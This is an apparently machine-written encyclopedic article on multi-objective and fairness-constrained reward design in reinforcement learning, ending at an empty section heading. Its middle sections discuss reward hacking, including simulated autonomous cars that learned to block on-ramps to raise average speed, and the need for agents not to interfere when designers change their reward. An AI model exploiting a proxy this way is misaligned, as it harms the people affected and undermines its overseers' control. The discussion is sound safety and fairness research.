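# Fairness-constrained and multi-objective reward design in reinforcement learning

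## Rewards, proxies and ways to combine several goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to time traffic signals, steer robots, run water reservoirs and choose what a recommender system shows. The agent learns only from the reward its designers write, so a reward that counts only speed or profit will usually produce behaviour that serves little else. Fairness-constrained and multi-objective reward design studies how to write rewards and build training environments so that an agent does its job efficiently while treating people fairly or keeping to moral limits.

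### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve randomness.

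Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates the model with a traffic signal. The state is the number of vehicles waiting on each approach to a crossroads, the actions are the phases of the lights, and the reward is minus the total number of vehicles waiting. The agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward over an episode or over time. Later rewards often count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

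$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

To choose well, the agent needs to know what an action leads to as well as its immediate reward. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the long-term return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose ten vehicles wait on the north-south road and four on the east-west road. A green light clears every vehicle on its road, and one new vehicle arrives on each road before the next decision. If north-south goes first, the total queue is 14, 6, 3, 3 and so on, which gives a return of −43.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If east-west goes first, the total queue is 14, 12, 3, 3 and so on, and the return is −49.1. Röpke computes both figures for a controller that serves the longer queue at every later decision. No controller does better at a junction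 this simple, so the figures are also the values of $Q^*$. Choosing east-west first therefore lowers the long-term return by 5.4.

In practice the agent seldom knows the probabilities and has to estimate action values from experience. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, keeps a table of estimates. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves one entry a little way towards what has just happened:

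$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates.

### Why the reward is a proxy

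That procedure doesn't test whether the reward is the right one. The true reward is what the designers, or the people affected, want, and people rarely write it down in full. The agent instead trains on a proxy reward, which is a measurable substitute. Röpke's reward counts only waiting vehicles, so a policy that never let pedestrians cross would lose no reward for doing so.

Designers sometimes use a proxy knowingly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a trading agent whose designer wanted a large volume of trades. His market model did not include volume, so he rewarded the agent for keeping its buying and selling prices close together, reasoning that a narrow gap attracts trade.

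More often, engineers build the proxy by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the usual routine for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a negative one for each period in which farmers go short of water, then trains the agent, looks at what it does and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that the engineer sees only the policies that a few settings produce, and the best of those can be far from the best available. They also object that the routine leaves engineers to make a decision about floods and farms that belongs to a government, and that a single score explains little afterwards. If a household robot smashes a vase, a single score can show only that swerving would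 have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner could then say which mattered more.

The opposing view is the reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues credit to Richard Sutton. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. They reply that converting several goals into one number may be possible in principle but impractical, or may leave a problem that standard algorithms cannot solve. There is some evidence that it can also give worse results in practice. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, a heavy-duty transmission part that must engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one reward covering both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining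 the aims, and some of its controllers outperformed those from the first.

One remedy for a flawed proxy is therefore to train on several proxies together. Behaviour that exploits a flaw in one measure often lowers the score on another. For example, a traffic-signal controller rewarded for both short queues and safety has less to gain from shortening the interval when every light is red. Adding proxies does nothing for a goal that nobody measures, and it helps little if all the proxies share the same flaw. A good score on the usual measures is also weak evidence of fairness. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is easy to construct an agent that performs as well as any agent could and is still unacceptably unfair. Using several proxies also means deciding how much of one goal to give up for another, a trade-off that a single proxy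 hides.

### Vector rewards and Pareto-optimality

A vector reward has one number for each goal, person or group. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then also a vector, $V^\pi = (V_1^\pi, \dots, V_n^\pi)$, so two policies may have no obvious ranking. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy Pareto-dominates it.

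Röpke gives four settings for a traffic signal, with delay in minutes per vehicle and safety on a scale from 0 to 10. Their delay and safety values are (10, 9), (8, 7), (12, 7) and (9, 7.5). The 12-minute setting is eliminated because the 8-minute one has less delay and is equally safe. The other three are Pareto-optimal, and that criterion alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The same happens to a dispatcher who serves two districts and has three plans for the day. The first plan spends the whole day in district one and makes ten deliveries there and none in district two, written (10, 0). The second spends the day in district two and makes (0, 10). The third splits the day between the districts, loses time on the road and makes (4, 4). None of these plans dominates another. To choose one, the dispatcher has to decide how to trade off deliveries in one district against deliveries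 in the other, and designers have three main ways to specify that trade-off.

### Linear weighting

The simplest is to turn the vector into one number by a weighted sum:

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 V_1^\pi + \dots + w_n V_n^\pi$$

A weighted sum is convenient because the designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives, which leaves an ordinary single-reward problem that any standard algorithm can handle. Sometimes a weighted sum is also exactly right. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices and the sum is the money the owner makes.

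Now give district one a weight of $w$ and district two a weight of $1-w$. The three plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever $w$ is, the better of the first two scores at least 5, so no linear weighting ever picks (4, 4). Adjusting the weights does not help. At $w = 0.51$ district one gets every delivery, at $w = 0.49$ district two does, and no value in between makes sharing the best plan. (Hayes and colleagues make the general point that doubling the weight on a goal need not double what the agent achieves on it.)

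The weighted sum misses the split plan because of the time lost on the road. If that plan had made (6, 6) deliveries, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. A weighted sum can find only policies that no mixture of other policies beats, and a compromise that lowers the total may well not be among them. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with the mine example. An owner with two kinds of client may prefer a site that has some of both minerals, but if that site is poorer overall, no set of prices will lead to its selection.

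### Constrained design and the Lagrange multiplier

A constrained design maximises one reward while another quantity must stay within a stated limit:

$$\max_\pi V_1^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_2^\pi \ge c$$

Roijers and colleagues explain that when the second goal is a constraint, any policy that breaks it ranks below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward. The designer can also state the constraint in units that people understand, such as deliveries per day.

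Most learning algorithms cannot handle such a condition directly, so designers turn it into a penalty whose size is not fixed in advance. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_1^\pi + \lambda\,(V_2^\pi - c)$$

Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent improves its policy for the current $\lambda$. Then the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the policy breaks the constraint, or lowers it, never below zero, if the policy meets the constraint by a margin. In effect, the procedure searches for the weight that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

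Suppose district one pays the dispatcher's fee, and the contract also requires an average of at least 3 deliveries a day in district two. Training starts at $\lambda = 0$ with the (10, 0) plan, which gives district two nothing, so $\lambda$ rises. The (10, 0) plan scores $10 - 3\lambda$, the (0, 10) plan $7\lambda$ and the split plan $4 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 7, 7 and 5. If $\lambda$ rises above 1, the agent switches to serving only district two, which more than meets the requirement, so $\lambda$ falls again. The best solution is at $\lambda = 1$ and mixes the two tied plans, using (10, 0) on 70% of days and (0, 10) on 30%, for an average of (7, 3).

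That satisfies the contract but leaves one district with nothing every day. For any given $\lambda$ the formula is a weighted sum, and the split plan is not optimal under any weighted sum. In practice, an agent that swings between two extremes during training may also be at either one when training stops, so the designer has to make sure that the final policy mixes the two.

The dispatcher could neglect a district every day because the contract constrained only the average. If it required 3 deliveries in district two each day, the (10, 0) plan would never be allowed, and the split plan would be the best remaining option for district one.

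### Welfare functions, judged on average or per episode

The third design scores the whole list of returns with a welfare function $W(V_1, \dots, V_n)$, which usually gives more weight to gains for the worse-off. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) reports three requirements that several researchers place on such functions. Impartiality means that the score doesn't depend on who gets which return. Equity means that moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, raises the score. Efficiency means that an outcome everyone prefers must score higher. Without it, giving everybody nothing could score the same as giving everybody an equal, large return.

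The strictest common choice is the minimum, which scores an outcome by its worst-off member alone. The generalised Gini function counts everyone but gives the worst-off the most weight. Another family, α-fairness, comes from computer networking and has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. A person with return $x$ adds $x^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ to the score, or $\log x$ when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is the total return. At $\alpha = 1$ it ranks outcomes by the product of the returns, which economists call Nash welfare, and as $\alpha$ grows its ranking approaches that of the minimum. If the formula scores each of the dispatcher's days separately, any $\alpha$ above about 0.24 favours the split plan.

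That "if" matters a great deal. Let $R$ be the vector of totals from a single episode, here a day's deliveries. A designer can apply the welfare function in two places:

$$\text{judged on average:}\;\; W(\mathbb{E}[R]) \qquad\qquad \text{judged per episode:}\;\; \mathbb{E}[W(R)]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) applies the welfare function to returns already averaged over episodes. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies it to each episode's totals and then averages the results. The two always agree when the function is a weighted sum, but with other welfare functions they can rank policies in opposite orders.

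Maximizing the minimum reward can favor different plans depending on whether the minimum is taken over average rewards or within each episode. For example, a dispatcher serving two districts might choose each morning between plans that give them rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). If the goal is to maximize the lower of the two districts' average rewards, the dispatcher should toss a coin between the first two plans, because each district then averages 5 instead of 4. If each day is scored by its worse-off district, the dispatcher should choose (4, 4), because the coin toss leaves one district with nothing every day.

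The same reversal occurs when the score is the product of the returns instead of their minimum. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small two-step problem with two returns. When the product is taken after averaging each return over episodes, an even mix of two lopsided actions scores 25, while a third action that no linear weighting selects scores 16. When the product is taken within each episode, the mix scores only 9 and the third action is best.

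Whether to judge a policy by its average results or by each outcome depends on whether good and bad outcomes cancel out for the people affected. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about time, an early arrival makes up for a late one, and it makes sense to judge the route on average. If the employer fines every late arrival, every trip has to be on time. In a clearer example from medicine, Roijers and colleagues imagine a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. This policy looks excellent on average, but both patients have reason to complain.

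The right episode length for the dispatcher depends on what the parcels hold, because it determines how long a district may go without deliveries. If the parcels hold hot meals, a good average over several days doesn't help a district that received none today. If they hold books, people can wait, and a week may be a sensible episode. Over a week, three days of (10, 0), three of (0, 10) and one of the split plan bring each district 34 deliveries, while using the split plan every day brings each 28.

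Judging per episode makes the learning problem harder, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. Roijers and colleagues give an example where the goal is to maximize the smaller of two totals. An agent reaches a state where it can collect either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it arrives with (3, 3), the first option is better, since it ends on (7, 7). If it arrives with (5, 0), the second is better, since it ends on (5, 5) and the first would end on (9, 4). A policy based only on the current state cannot get both cases right. The usual solution is to add the running totals to the state. Kim and colleagues then reward the agent at each step with the change in the welfare of those totals. These rewards add up exactly to the welfare of the finished episode, so ordinary algorithms can use them. The drawback is that the agent has many more states to learn about.

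### Individual fairness, group fairness and the price of either

The entries of a vector reward can stand for people or for groups, and fairness means something different in each case. Under individual fairness, people who are alike in the relevant respects should get similar treatment, and nobody should lose out to a weaker candidate. Group fairness compares totals or averages across groups such as districts, sexes or races. The dispatcher's split plan treats the two districts equally as groups, and would still do so if all four deliveries in district two went to the same street.

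Group fairness and individual fairness can conflict. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a decision-maker, such as a lender, who selects people by a score. Its fairness rule requires the average scores of two groups to differ by no more than a set amount $\alpha$ (unrelated to the α of α-fairness) after the decisions have had their effect. The most profitable policy without this rule is one cut-off score for everybody, but the best policy under the rule may need a different cut-off for each group. One person may then get a loan while another with the same score does not. Gajane and colleagues list the feasibility of each kind of fairness among the field's open problems.

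Fairness of either kind may cost something, and the price of fairness is the share of the best achievable return that is lost when the fairness requirement is imposed:

$$\text{price of fairness} = 1 - \frac{\text{best return under the fairness requirement}}{\text{best return without it}}$$

The measure did not begin with learning agents. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) traces it to studies of resource allocation from 2011 and 2012.

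If the dispatcher's return is the total number of deliveries, the maximum is 10 a day. The 70/30 mix also averages 10, so the contract's constraint does not lower the return, although the mix leaves one district with no deliveries each day. The split plan makes 8 deliveries, a loss of 20%. These losses depend on whose return one counts. District one pays the fee, and its own deliveries fall from 10 to 7 under the constraint and to 4 under the split plan, losses of 30% and 60%.

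Published figures for the price of fairness need the same care, because researchers compute them differently. Jabbari and Wang take the worst case over every possible population. They prove that, for a single round of decisions, this price approaches 100% as the permitted gap between the groups shrinks to zero, and that this can happen even when the two groups' scores have almost identical distributions. A typical lender might lose far less. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) instead reports the percentage change in reward when a fairness penalty is added to a standard training algorithm, separately for agents with and without a sensitive attribute. In those experiments, the fairer policies reduced reward by similar proportions for advantaged and disadvantaged agents.

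## A recommender system whose reward leaves goals out

Designers can weigh fairness against profit only if both appear in the reward, but they often leave out goals that are hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the effects of such omissions, using the example of a system that ranks posts or videos for a platform's users.

The platform's designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue ($s_A$), the quality of engagement ($s_B$), the diversity of content ($s_C$) and the well-being of the community ($s_D$). Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward the system for revenue and quality alone. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and users' limited attention caps the sum of their squares:

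$$U = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D, \qquad s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100$$

The system starts from a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the same result for every pair of attributes the designers might have rewarded.

Suppose, for example, that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16, and that no attribute can go below zero. Shifting attention towards revenue and quality brings the feed to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is 10 there and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting attention the same way. Utility falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1) and ends at 14.1, when diversity and well-being have both reached zero.

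### When the harm has no limit

The general model allows any number of attributes. People want more of each, resources are limited, and each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the agent's method except that it keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum.

They first prove that if this process converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed attention to raise revenue and get a higher reward, so the process would not have converged.

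That outcome may be tolerable if the floors are high. For the harm to have no limit, two conditions must hold:

- For any level of utility, a large enough change in any direction leads either to a state that resources cannot support or to one below that level. (Formally, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level form a compact set, ignoring the floors.)
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

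Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, gives a two-attribute example that makes the mechanism easy to see. Call the attributes revenue, $x$, and well-being, $y$. True utility is $x + y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so each extra unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has both at 3.32. If the proxy counts only revenue, the agent moves down this table:

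| Well-being $y$ | Highest possible revenue $x$ | True utility $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Revenue can never pass 4.32, but the agent can always get slightly closer by giving up more well-being. Between the last two rows, it gives up 8 units of well-being for about 0.02 of revenue. The proxy includes revenue but not well-being, so without a floor on well-being, the agent will keep making this trade indefinitely.

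The result depends on diminishing returns. If the resource limit were $x + y \le 5$ and true utility were $x + 2y$, an agent that maximised $y$ alone would do no harm, because each unit of $y$ would be worth more than the unit of $x$ it displaced.

Neth has two objections to the theorem. The first is that floors may well be high enough to prevent a loss. With a floor of zero in the example, the agent stops at a utility of 4.25, which is a loss if it started at (3, 3) but a gain if it started at (2, 2). The second is that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm under such a function too.

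Neth proposes a condition that is easier to apply. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A platform meets it if no amount of revenue could make up for reducing its users' well-being to the minimum. Neither version includes an estimate of how soon the decline begins.

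Research on real feeds suggests that engagement omits things users care about. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds young adults put together for themselves differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did.

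Adding the missing goals may not make a platform much less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

### Remedies and what they require

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole state, so that the agent must keep every unmentioned attribute at its initial value. In the two-attribute example, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and holds well-being at 3 can raise revenue to 3.58. True utility rises from 6 to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64, and every gain in the proxy also raises true utility. However, the agent must detect and preserve many attributes that nobody has written down. The remedy also achieves nothing when resources are already fully used, as in the feed at (1, 1, 7, 7).

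The designers could instead inspect the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the agent off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this alone guarantees nothing. Between two inspections, an agent could greatly reduce well-being for a small gain in revenue, so the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

They therefore add the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise a mentioned one. The designers should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on the attribute:

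$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $C$ measures the use of resources. Close to the current state, any increase in such a proxy also increases true utility.

In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers' original reward, which counts only revenue and quality, was therefore the right one to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop optimizing that reward. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being have higher sensitivities, and continuing to optimize the original reward does harm.

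This method works only if the agent changes the world little between inspections and does not interfere when the designers change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under the assumptions of both remedies, combining them leads to the best possible state. At each step, the designers reward the most and least sensitive attributes, while the agent holds all the others constant.

Neth replies that designers who could measure every attribute and its effect on true utility would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop optimising when true utility starts to fall. Designers then need to know only whether it is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to determine when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

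### A proxy that stops tracking the true reward

The proxies so far fail because they omit something, but a proxy can also fail after tracking the true reward well under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few autonomous cars that help regulate traffic on a simulated highway. The true reward is minus the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely and average speed rose, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

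Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, here a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Optimisation tends to lead to situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, such as a car stopping permanently on a ramp, and the correlation may not hold there.

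Their remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

$J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the return on the proxy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. $\mu$ measures how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The divergence $\chi^2$ is large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

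A policy is guaranteed to earn more true reward than the reference policy if its gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the gain must exceed 0.6 standard deviations. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches.

Small differences in action can add up, so the penalty compares the situations that policies reach. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step took glucose far outside the healthy range.

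The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in three simulators, where higher is better:

| Simulator | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, the penalty achieves more than 80% of the improvement that training on the true reward would bring over the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions, it achieves about 11%. These results somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because they use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer could not normally observe the true reward.

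In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that the method relies on one proxy and gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. They train the agent against the least favourable reward that still has the stated correlation with the proxy. In their tests this gave better worst-case returns than the original method.

Staying close to a reference policy can also preserve unfairness. If the reference policy already neglects one district, a policy close to it will probably neglect that district too.

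### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must specify to make a fixed reward safe for a very capable agent. They consider rewards that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about, and assume that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy reward exactly.

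They define catastrophe using two baselines. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A powerful agent that pursues a goal unrelated to what people want is likely to do far worse. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

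$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

Here $v$ is approximately the true reward from optimising an unrelated goal, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart $V^\dagger$ and $v$ are when both are treated as probabilities. The value $p$ is the highest average chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring an outcome about. This chance matters because a good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify a long list of alternatives.

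The bound is only 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, when $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic values are far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe reward is impractical therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

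It also depends on how far lessons about one outcome carry over to others. The basic theorem assumes they don't carry over at all. A second version allows groups of equally valuable outcomes, but a designer still learns nothing about one group from another. Human feedback may generalise much better than that.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about agents with limited capabilities. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the harmless baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. They suggest that developers can limit optimisation by keeping the agent close to a base policy or by stopping training early. Their theorems cover only rewards fixed in advance, so a designer who keeps updating the proxy may avoid the problem.

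### Fairness goals as proxies

An attribute in these models can be anything people value, including, as Neth notes, the well-being of a single person. If the reward leaves out the well-being of a person or group, the agent gains by taking resources from them whenever it can use those resources to raise its score. It may do so even if its designers never intended to disadvantage anyone.

Including everyone in the reward is not enough either. The drivers on the blocked ramps counted towards average speed, but only as a few slow cars. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off wrongly. An agent that maximises such a proxy reaches a Pareto-optimal point, but for any such point, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example,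 a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

A reward can include the wrong measure of fairness, or give the right one the wrong weight. A penalty on the gap between two groups' average returns shrinks by the same amount whether the better-off group loses or the worse-off group gains. As Laidlaw and colleagues put it, constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A city that caps the difference in waiting times between two districts still has to decide whose waiting to count, and a traffic controller can meet the cap by slowing down the faster district.

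## Hiring under a rule never to favour the worse choice

A designer can pursue fairness by restricting how the agent chooses instead of adding fairness to the reward. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) do this in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a firm that hires repeatedly and learns from the results. Under their rule, the firm may never give a worse choice a higher probability than a better one, where "better" means better for the firm in the long run. They prove that this rule can make learning exponentially slower, even though the firm already wants to make the better choice.

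### The one-step rule

Four of the five authors had proposed the rule a year earlier for a simpler problem. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) consider a lender who picks an applicant from one of $k$ groups in each round and then sees whether the loan pays off. This is a "bandit" problem because nothing the lender does affects later rounds. A learner is fair if, with high probability, it never picks one group with a higher probability than another unless the first group's average reward is higher. When the lender can see details of each applicant, the rule applies to individuals, so an applicant from a weaker group who is as good as a rival must have at least the same chance of being picked. The rule does not require equal selection rates across groups.

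The lender doesn't know the averages at first, so the learner keeps a confidence interval for each group, a range that very probably contains the true average. While two intervals overlap, either group could be better, and the learner has to pick both equally often. Suppose three groups have intervals of 0.6 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.3 to 0.55. The first group is clearly better than the third, but the second might be level with either. The learner must pick the second group as often as the first, and the third as often as the second, so it picks all three equally often. It can drop a group only when no chain of overlapping intervals connects that group to the leader.

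With $k$ groups, an ordinary learner starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to $k$. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair learner needs about $k^3$ rounds, and that no fair algorithm can do better in the worst case. For ten groups, that is about 100 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. In the worst case, neighbouring groups' averages differ by only about $1/(3k)$. Detecting such a small difference takes around $k^2$ observations of a group, and each group gets only one round in $k$, so the total is around $k^3$ rounds.

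How much fairness slows learning depends heavily on how rewards relate to what the lender can see. Suppose people repay only if they meet every item on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. The number of rounds a fair learner needs may then grow exponentially with the number of features. At the other extreme, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a fixed set of options whose rewards are linear in the visible features. There, fairness raises the reward lost to learning over $T$ rounds from the order of $\log T$ to $(\log T)^2$. Over a million rounds, this is an increase by a factor of about 14, again ignoring constants.

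*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, a 2016 follow-up by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, calls the rule "meritocratic fairness" and proves better guarantees for linear rewards. Other researchers use the same name for different rules. In *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026), for example, it means choosing each option in proportion to its merit.

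### The rule in long-term values

The one-step rule ignores how hiring decisions change the firm's workforce and the pool of people who apply next. Suppose recruits from a familiar pool are worth 1 to the firm in each round. Recruits from an unfamiliar pool are worth only 0.8 at first, but hiring them once attracts stronger applicants, which makes every later round worth 1.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action value $Q^*$ is 11.6 for the unfamiliar pool and 11.44 for the familiar one. The unfamiliar pool is therefore better in the long run, but the one-step rule would forbid the firm from favouring it.

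Jabbari and colleagues therefore define merit by $Q^*$. Let $\mathcal{L}(s,a,h)$ be the probability that the learner picks action $a$ in state $s$ after history $h$. The learner is fair if, for every pair of actions,

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h)$$

The rule must hold in every environment, state and round, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the learner's observations. Two equally good actions must have equal probabilities, because the rule applies in both directions. It also covers the learning period, since an applicant whom the firm wrongly rejects while learning gains nothing from its later fairness.

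There are two relaxations, each with a tolerance $\alpha$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of that letter). Approximate-choice fairness tolerates a small difference in probability:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h) - \alpha$$

In hiring, the firm may favour a worse pool slightly, however much worse it is. Approximate-action fairness tolerates a small difference in quality instead:

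$$Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h)$$

The firm may now favour a slightly worse pool as strongly as it likes, but never a much worse one. Suppose pools A, B and C have long-term values of 10, 9.5 and 6. The table shows which hiring policies each rule allows:

| Chance of hiring from A, B, C | Exact rule | Approximate-choice, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Approximate-action, $\alpha = 1$ |
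|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One third each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 32%, 32%, 36% | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Small tolerances can add up because $Q^*$ measures an option's value when all later choices are optimal. A firm that always takes an option worse by $\alpha$ can lose as much as $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is ten times $\alpha$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

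### A chain that takes a million steps

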